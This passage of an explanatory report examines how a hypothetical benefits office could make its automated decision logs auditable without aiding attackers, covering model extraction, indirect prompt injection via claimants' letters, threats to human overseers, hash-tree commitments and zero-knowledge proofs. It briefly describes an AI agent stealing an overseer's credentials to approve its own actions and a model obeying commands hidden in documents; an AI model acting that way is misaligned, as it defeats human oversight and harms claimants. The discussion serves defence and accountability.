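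LIME did help by grouping numbers into ranges. Using the edges of those ranges as test values improved agreement by up to 41 points. But the edges come from the spread of the data, not from the model, so an attacker with similar data can calculate them. The researchers' own attack, which used no explanations, beat the explanation-guided one by an average of 7 points on numerical data.

These results are compatible with Milli and colleagues' results, because a gradient gives exact amounts while a ranking gives only an order. The office could therefore probably list a decision's main reasons in order without making its model much easier to copy, whereas exact Shapley values can reveal the weights. Magara and colleagues assumed that the attacker could see the model's probabilities, knew what type of model it was and had some similar data. They did not test neural networks or other uses of the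 explanations.

In *SoK*, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, and found no type of explanation that was always unsafe and no defence that always worked. They also point out that a service can limit how many questions each user asks, but that this doesn't help once the answers are public. An office that publishes explanations therefore has to decide in advance how much they reveal together.

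An attacker with a copy of the model could test forged claims, or look for traces of the people in its training data, without the office noticing. A supplier could also lose a trade secret. The extra harm is small for the invented office's three weights, because the explanations given to suspended claimants can reveal them anyway.

### Software versions and source code

A log entry might list every program that handled the case, with its version number. The UK guidance *Making source code open and reusable* warns that exact version numbers make it easier for attackers to spot outdated software. An auditor needs the formula's version to recalculate the claimant's score, but that version doesn't help anyone break into a server. The office can therefore publish "formula version 3" and keep the version of its database software private.

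Governments have more experience publishing source code than logs, and source code exposes far more. In May 2026 NHS England was reportedly preparing to make most of its public code private, for fear that AI systems would scan it for weaknesses. In *NHS England should not hide public code behind closed doors* (2026), FSFE, a group that campaigns for free software, objected that attackers can still study the running systems and that copies of the code remain in circulation. The withdrawals continued, according to *Public code does not stay public by itself* (Näder, 2026).

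The Government Digital Service disagreed with NHS England and told the public sector to keep its code open by default, as The Stack's *UK gov tells public sector to keep publishing code* reported. Its guidance, *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*, concedes that source code gives attackers a modest advantage, which may grow as AI improves, but attributes most of the risk to the weaknesses themselves and to slow repairs. Under the guidance, a department that wants to keep code closed should identify the attacker, what publication would add and a realistic path to harm, and should review the exception periodically.

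In November 2026, a researcher found more than 100 serious flaws in UK government code, according to *Researcher Finds 100-Plus Flaws in UK Government Code* (Lojo, 2026). Those flaws would have existed in private code too, and publication gave outsiders a chance to find and report them, but it also gave attackers a chance to find them. *Researchers ‘god-tier’ flaws and leaked credentials in UK government’s open source codebases* (Kobie, 2026) also reports leaked credentials, which are a clearer case against careless publication because the danger comes from publishing them.

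### Instructions and hostile text

If the office used a language model, it would write standing instructions to be included with every case. These might specify which facts to consider, which databases to search and when to refer a case to a caseworker. The public has a good reason to want to see them, because they serve much the same purpose as a written policy. But if the same model is available to rent or download, an attacker could give it the published instructions and have a useful imitation of the office's system, without extracting billions of parameters. The attacker could then test forged files on it until one succeeded.

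The instructions would also help an attacker write hostile text to plant in a document. A language model reads its instructions and the claimant's letters as one stream of text, and it may follow a command hidden in a letter. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Keeping the instructions secret makes the attack harder to tailor but doesn't prevent it. The office would do better to limit the damage, for instance by letting the model read only one claimant's file at a time and preventing it from restarting payments or editing the log.

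If a published log reproduced a claimant's letter in full, any command hidden in it would also reach the software of everyone who analysed the log, including an auditor's AI system.

### Attacks on the overseers

Attackers can target human oversight itself. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, treats an AI system's overseers and their tools as a single computer application. It maps how information flows between users, the AI system, overseers and managers, then looks for weak points using STRIDE, a standard checklist of six kinds of threat. The table applies the checklist to the invented office.

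| Threat | Possible attack on the office | Published information that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing (using a false identity) | An email that seems to come from IT support tricks a caseworker into giving away a password | Names and email addresses |
| Tampering | Hostile text in a letter changes the model's recommendation | Standing instructions |
| Repudiation (hiding who did what) | A bribed caseworker restores a payment and alters the log | Which caseworker handles which claims |
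| Information disclosure | Someone intercepts files on their way to a caseworker | Internal network addresses |
| Denial of service | A flood of traffic disables the review screen | The address of the review system |
| Elevation of privilege | The AI system gains the power to overrule caseworkers | Details of access rights |

Denial of service would be especially harmful if payments stopped automatically whenever no caseworker intervened. The office could avoid this by requiring a review before each suspension.

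Ditz and colleagues say that people's motives and freedom to act need protection. Threats can take away an overseer's freedom to act, and bribes can change what they are trying to achieve. A log that named caseworkers would show an attacker whom to threaten or bribe, particularly if it also showed who restored payments most often. The researchers also consider an AI agent that steals an overseer's credentials and approves its own actions, which would bypass human oversight.

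The study is theoretical and does not estimate how likely any of these attacks are. It also counts transparency as a defence, because information about a system's components and training data makes tampering easier to detect. Its other recommendations include encryption, training staff to recognise manipulation, and hiring people to test the system by attacking it.

The office could withhold the names of junior staff and still show who is responsible. It could publish the names of the senior officials who approved the weights and the threshold, and give auditors the caseworkers' identities in confidence.

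### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtained its design, so that only the key has to be secret. A key is easy to replace after a leak, whereas a design is hard to replace, and making the design public lets many experts look for faults. The Government Digital Service's *Don’t be afraid to code in the open* (2017) compares this to padlocks, which people can understand without being able to open them. *Making source code open and reusable* gives the example of SHA-3, a cryptographic standard that the US government chose through a nine-year open process.

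The principle also applies well to access control. If caseworkers log in with a password and a code from a separate device, an attacker gains little from knowing this. A login system that is safe only while nobody knows how it works needs to be fixed regardless of what the office publishes.

It doesn't apply well to a score that relies on hidden criteria, because the score has no key. The office could treat the score's weights as the key, but each published score would reveal part of them. The office also couldn't simply replace the weights after a leak, because it would then suspend different people and have to justify that change on grounds other than the leak.

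Random reviews of claims below 50 points fit the principle better. The office could publish how many of these claims it reviews and exactly how it selects them, and hide only this month's random draw. It can replace that draw next month without changing the rules for anyone.

Official policies don't always separate the two cases. DWP's *Open-Source Code Publishing Policy*, updated in February 2026, encourages staff to publish code but bans publishing security functions and anti-fraud rules. The ban on anti-fraud rules is easier to defend. *Making source code open and reusable* says that code for security functions does not need to be closed. Some of DWP's older systems may not have been built to withstand scrutiny, but that would be a reason to replace them as well as to keep their code closed. *Coding in the open*, the policy of HMCTS, the courts service in England and Wales, is closer to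 Kerckhoffs's principle. It tells developers to share the logic but not the credentials, with a temporary exception for some critical functions such as fraud detection.

### Which parts of a log are dangerous

For the invented office, most of the security risk is in fields that outside readers hardly need.

| Field | Security risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords, keys and internal addresses | Very high | They can give direct access to the system |
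| Caseworkers' names and contact details | High | They help with deception, bribery and threats |
| Full text of claimants' documents | High | It exposes private facts and may contain hostile text |
| Exact versions of supporting software | High if repairs are slow | They point to known weaknesses |
| Standing instructions of a language model | Medium | They help attackers rehearse, but the public has a strong interest in them |
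| Inputs with exact scores or Shapley values | Medium, or low if the formula is already public | They reveal the weights |
| Outcome, legal ground, month, formula version and appeal result | Low | They give little help with breaking in or copying the model |

Fields that are low-risk on their own can be revealing in combination, as the tribunal in Hurfurt's case said of DWP's documents. For example, anyone with the staff rota could use the exact time of a decision to identify the caseworker. The office could publish only the month, or wait until the rota is out of date.

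## How can decisions be checked without publishing everything?

The benefits office could publish the month of each suspension and give the exact time only to an auditor. This is an example of tiered access, in which people see different parts of the same record depending on what they need to check.

| Who gets access | What they see | What they can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The affected person | Their own entry and the reasons | Whether the facts are right | They can't compare their case with others |
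| An internal overseer, such as a caseworker | The whole file | Whether the decision is right, before it takes effect | They work for the office |
| A court or regulator in closed session | Any record it can demand, including secrets | Whether the office's account matches its records | The public can't see the evidence |
| Vetted researchers | Entries without names, under strict conditions | Patterns that nobody else has looked for | Approval is slow, and others can't easily repeat the work |
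| The public, through totals | Counts and error rates | Trends and differences between groups | The office decides how to count |
| The public, through the full log | Every entry | Anything the entries contain | It exposes claimants and helps attackers |

The Digital Services Act combines most of these levels, as the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* describes. Very large platforms must send notices to users, submit entries to the Transparency Database, publish totals every six months, give approved researchers internal data and undergo a yearly audit.

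Regulators and courts can usually see the most. A court can examine a secret in private, as the CJEU requires for disputed trade secrets and as the tribunal did in Hurfurt's case. Regulators can demand figures that a company has never compiled for the public. In February 2026 Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, told Meta, TikTok and X to provide detailed data on content moderation, including how many users had seen harmful content. The companies challenged this in the High Court and lost, but only in October, eight months after the request, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026).

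### Researchers and platform data

Researchers can investigate questions that a regulator has no time for. Article 40 of the DSA gives them two routes. They can ask a platform directly for data that is already public, such as posts, or they can apply to a national regulator for access to internal data. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, from the Irish media regulator, lists seven criteria for the second route. Applicants must:

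- belong to a research organisation
- be independent of commercial interests
- disclose their funding
- be able to keep the data secure and confidential
- need the data they request, for the period they request
- study systemic risks in the EU and what platforms do about them
- commit to publishing their results free of charge

The regulator in the platform's home country decides on applications. Ireland's regulator was responsible for 15 of the 25 services covered (Coimisiún na Meán, 2025), so it receives most applications.

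Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They had approved none by 16 September, nearly eleven months after the process opened, according to a conference talk reported in Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026).

Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), one of the rejected teams, describe their application in *If at first you don't succeed*. They wanted to study paid political content on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election, and asked for public posts that were hard to collect and internal material such as TikTok's enforcement guidelines. They applied through the Dutch regulator on 28 October 2025, the day the EU's portal opened, but its assessment turned out to be only an opinion. Their application was refused on 19 February 2026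 after failing five of the seven criteria. They could not prove that they worked at universities because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish regulator.

Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame. They applied before the regulators had published guidance and treated a legal procedure like a grant application. They now advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start. This may be reasonable for data about elections, but it favours large universities and leaves out journalists, who did much of the work on the Rotterdam and Swedish models.

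Researchers have also had difficulty accessing public data. This was part of the reason for the 120 million euro fine on X, which Marsh and Seiling (2026) discuss in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*. According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, the Commission found that X had set restrictive eligibility rules, delayed its reviews and blocked researchers from collecting public data themselves.

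Bruns notes that researchers have to guess what internal data a platform holds, because the catalogues that platforms publish are superficial. A benefits office could avoid this by publishing a list of the columns in its decision log. It could also prepare one standard dataset without names, which researchers could analyse in a secure room, taking away only their results. A body outside the office should decide, within a fixed time, which researchers get access.

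### Delay, samples and test cases

The office can also limit what it discloses by delaying publication. This works for information that goes out of date, such as the staff rota, but it does little for privacy, since a neighbour could still recognise a claimant's entry two years later. The delay should apply only to the public, because the claimant needs the reasons in time to appeal.

Another option is for an auditor to check a random sample of entries. If a share s of the entries is false and the auditor checks n of them, then:

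chance of finding at least one false entry ≈ 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

Suppose 100 of the office's 10,000 entries were false. A sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 10 were false, the chance would fall to 26%, so sampling can detect widespread falsification but will probably miss a few entries falsified as favours for friends. The office must not choose the sample or know it in advance, or it could fix those entries before the check.

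An auditor can test the formula on invented claimants without exposing any real person. For example, the auditor could make up a claimant with two address changes, three late documents and seven months since the last review, run the formula and publish everything. But the office could run one version of the formula for the auditor and another for real claimants, or edit log entries before an audit. To prevent this, the auditor needs a way to lock the formula and the log against changes.

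### Fixing the log without revealing it

A commitment is a short published code that fixes a hidden record. The office could commit to a whole day's decisions as follows:

1. Write each entry in a standard format and add a long random number to it.
2. Put each entry through a hash function, such as SHA-256, which turns any text into a code of 64 characters.
3. Join the codes in pairs and hash each pair, then pair and hash the results, until only one code is left. This code is called the root.
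4. Publish the root somewhere the office can't edit, such as an official gazette.

The same text always gives the same hash, but changing a single digit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash, or to recover an unknown text except by guessing. The random number prevents guessing. Without it, a neighbour could try every plausible combination of the claimant's three counts, only a few thousand in all, and see which one gave the right hash.

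With four entries, A to D, the tree looks like this:

| Level | Contents |
|---|---|
| Entries | A, B, C, D |
| Hashes of entries | a, b, c, d |
| Hashes of pairs | p = hash(a, b), q = hash(c, d) |
| Root | hash(p, q) |

Suppose C is the claimant's entry. The office sends the claimant C, its random number and the hashes d and p. The claimant's software hashes C to get c, combines c with d to get q, and combines p with q. If the result equals the published root, the log contained that exact entry when the office published the root. The claimant learns nothing useful about A, B or D.

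A tree of 1,048,576 entries has 20 levels of pairing, so 20 hashes prove that it includes a particular entry. They take up 640 bytes, which would fit in a QR code on the claimant's letter. Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof.

Suppose the office suspended the claimant in March, and the claimant complained in May that one document had arrived on time. If the office changed the arrival date in its log before the hearing, the altered entry would no longer match the March root, and the tribunal would detect the change. The office could correct an honest mistake by adding a new entry and leaving the old one in place.

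### Certificate Transparency

The web already relies on logs of this kind. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it checks a certificate that links the bank's name to an encryption key. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates. In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued false certificates for Google and other sites. Engineers at Google then developed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that use hash trees. Browsers such as Chrome and Safari now reject a publicly issued certificate unless it comes with signed evidence that it was submitted to the logs.

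In September 2015 Google used the logs to find a certificate for google.com that it had never requested. Symantec, the company that had issued it, investigated and reported 23 unauthorised test certificates. Google found more in the logs within minutes, and Symantec's next audit found over 2,600 more.

This was possible because anyone can read the certificates, so Google could look for its own name, and because browsers reject certificates without evidence of logging. A benefits log would lack both features unless a law provided a substitute. Each claimant could check only their own entry. The equivalent of the browsers' check would be a rule that a suspension has no effect until the office has logged it and sent the claimant the hashes.

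Kroll, Huey and colleagues proposed using commitments for public decisions in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017). They point out that publishing an agency's source code does not prove that the agency used that code in a given case. Under their proposal, the agency commits to its rule before it makes any decisions, and then to the inputs and result of each one. It also proves that the rule produces that result from those inputs, without revealing the rule or the inputs. If a court later orders the agency to reveal the rule, the court can confirm that it is the one the agency committed to. This is meant to show that the agency applied the same rule to everyone and did not change it to target somebody.

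### Proving a result without showing the file

This proposal uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. The benefits office could publish one commitment to its formula and another to the claimant's record. It could then prove that this formula, applied to this record, gives a score of at least 50. In general, such a proof shows that the committed model produced this result from the committed inputs.

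Most systems rely on a fact about polynomials, which are expressions such as 2x³ + 5x + 1. Two different polynomials of degree 3 can agree at no more than three points. The office turns every step of the calculation into an equation, such as 10 × 2 = 20, and combines the equations into a claim that two polynomials are equal. The checker then tests the claim at a random point. If the claim is false and there are two billion possible points, the chance that the two sides agree at the chosen point is less than two in a billion. Random values mixed into the calculation keep the real numbers hidden.

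This is easy for a formula with three weights, but a language model does billions of multiplications for each token (a word or part of a word), so proofs about language models have been slow. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, list published results and warn that differences in hardware, security and input length prevent direct comparison. The table combines some of these results with newer figures.

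| System | Model and number of parameters | Proving time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2, about 0.1 billion | 21.8 seconds for one pass | Yes |
| zkLLM | Llama-2, 7 billion | 388 seconds for one pass | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion, of which 16 billion are active per token | About 9 seconds for each 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |

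Qu, Sun and colleagues presented *zkGPT* in 2025. The zkLLM figure comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), which timed zkLLM, a 2024 system, for comparison. FlashProve and Sable both appeared in November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve as a way for a provider to commit to a model and then prove that the model produced each response. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) gives the figures for both systems.

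Sable's proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. At that price, proofs for 10,000 suspensions would cost $640 and take one graphics processor about 11 days. FlashProve's proving time is 71 to 93 times what a fast server needs to read the same text, according to Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*. Money is therefore no longer the main obstacle for an office that makes a few thousand important decisions a month, but several practical problems remain:

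- **Length.** FlashProve's measured runs cover 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. Sable has proved 16,384 tokens in 398 seconds, but a 50-page case file could be longer than that.
- **Coverage.** By default, a FlashProve proof checks one token. This would suit a model that answers only "suspend" or "continue", but not one that writes its reasons first. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, by a looser test.
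- **Accuracy.** Ordinary models use rounded decimals whose results can vary with the hardware, so both systems prove a version that uses whole numbers. Sable's version agrees with the original about the most likely next token 86.3% of the time. The office would have to use the whole-number version for its real decisions, or the proof would be about a different calculation.
- **Secrecy.** Sable's proofs reveal some of the calculation to whoever checks them, so Solberg intends them for auditors and for models whose weights are public. About 20,000 proofs would leak the weights of a closed model.

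Language models also involve chance. In the earlier example, the model suspended the claimant in 80 of 100 runs on the same file. A caseworker who wanted to help a friend could run such a file five times and have a 67% chance of getting at least one "continue" from a genuine run. To prevent this, someone outside the office has to influence the random numbers, and the log has to show that the office ran the file only once. Sable's proof covers the random choice of each token, but FlashProve's does not.

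Spot checks take less computation. Song proposes proving random parts of the ordinary calculation, which avoids the need for the whole-number version. At the default setting, though, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method that commits to a run with a hash tree in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals one path through the model. Checking takes about 12 milliseconds, but the checker sees the weights and values on that path.

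Proofs can also make test cases more trustworthy. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves how well a committed model performs on inputs that an auditor chooses. A 512-token test took 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters and 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. If the office had committed to the same model for its real decisions, it could not swap in a better one for the test.

The proofs would be excessive for the three-weight formula, because an auditor with access to the log can recalculate 10,000 scores in a second. They are most useful when a supplier refuses to show its model even to an auditor, or when the public has reason to doubt the auditor.

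### False inputs, unjust rules and missing entries

A proof takes the committed inputs as given, so it would not catch a document that a clerk had stamped late. Song explicitly excludes the truth of outside tools' output from what is proved, so an agent that received a wrong address from another agency's database could still produce a valid proof.

A proof that software followed a rule also cannot show that the rule is just. Such a proof would have confirmed that South Africa's grant software applied its rules correctly, even to the applicants it wrongly excluded.

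The hash tree also can't show that the log is complete. The office could stop a payment without logging the decision, enter the same case twice with different reasons, or publish one root and show a tribunal another. Publishing the root in a single official place addresses the last problem, and unique case numbers make duplicates easier to find. To find missing entries, an auditor needs a record that the office doesn't control. If the bank's records show that 10,040 people stopped receiving payments because of suspensions and the log has 10,000 entries, 40 decisions are missing. Claimants whose letters have no valid hashes can report their own cases, but not everyone will check.

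### Who should see what in the benefits office

The table shows how these methods apply to the office's log. The tribunal sees only the entries relevant to an appeal, and researchers see entries without names.

| Field | Who sees individual entries | What the public sees | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and case number | Claimant, caseworker, tribunal, auditor | Nothing | Outsiders don't need to know who the person is |
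| The three counts | Claimant, caseworker, tribunal, auditor, researchers | Totals with noise added | They are needed to check the score, but together they can identify people |
| Claimants' documents and free text | Claimant, caseworker, tribunal, auditor for sampled cases | Nothing | They can prove a count wrong, but contain private facts |
| Score and reasons | Claimant, caseworker, tribunal, auditor, researchers | Number of people in each score band | The claimant needs them to appeal |
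| Age, sex and ethnicity, where the office holds them | Claimant, auditor, researchers | Error rates for each group | They reveal bias, but the caseworker doesn't need them |
| Outcome, legal ground and appeal result | Claimant, caseworker, tribunal, auditor, researchers | Totals with noise added | They show how often the office is wrong |
| Caseworker's identity | Auditor, and tribunal if relevant | Names of the senior officials who approved the rule | It could help someone bribe or threaten staff |
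| Current methods of checking addresses | Staff who need them, auditor, tribunal in closed session | A description after a delay | They would help a cheat this month |
| Weights, threshold and version | Everyone | Everything, with past versions | People can work them out from explanations anyway |
| Root of the log and number of entries | Everyone | Everything, every day | They expose later changes and reveal no one's record |

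The row on age, sex and ethnicity requires sensitive data that the office may not hold and would then have to collect. The office could ask a random sample of claimants, rather than all of them, and keep the answers out of their case files.

### Does closed review just replace one kind of trust with another?

Under this arrangement, the public can't read most of the evidence and has to rely on people who can, and those people may miss problems. Vienna's city council accepted an explanation for CK that a court had already found inadequate. Symantec's first investigation missed most of its own unauthorised certificates, and outsiders noticed them only because the log was public. Goanta and Iamnitchi add that if researchers can't share sensitive data outside their team, others will struggle to validate or reproduce the findings.

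Publishing the reviewer's report only partly solves the problem. Very large platforms have to publish their DSA audits and risk assessments, but *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) calls the documents "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand". Scott and Jahangir built an AI tool to help people search them. The platforms also pay for their own audits.

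Commitments allow the public to check some of the auditor's work. Before the office publishes its root, the auditor could announce that the next national lottery draw will determine the sample. Anyone could then calculate which 300 entries the auditor had to open. The auditor would publish a short result for each position in the log, such as "entry 4,812: score correct, one document missing", which identifies nobody. A second auditor with a different employer could reopen 30 of the same entries. If the first auditor had got 10% of the 300 wrong, the second would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one mistake.

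This makes a careless or dishonest reviewer much easier to catch, although two auditors with the same training may overlook the same thing. It also doesn't help with questions the log can't answer, such as whether people should lose points because the office was slow to review them. That is a matter for claimants, voters and legislators as much as for auditors, and they can argue about it only if they can read the rule. The office should therefore publish the rule and use closed review mainly for claimants' files and current investigations.
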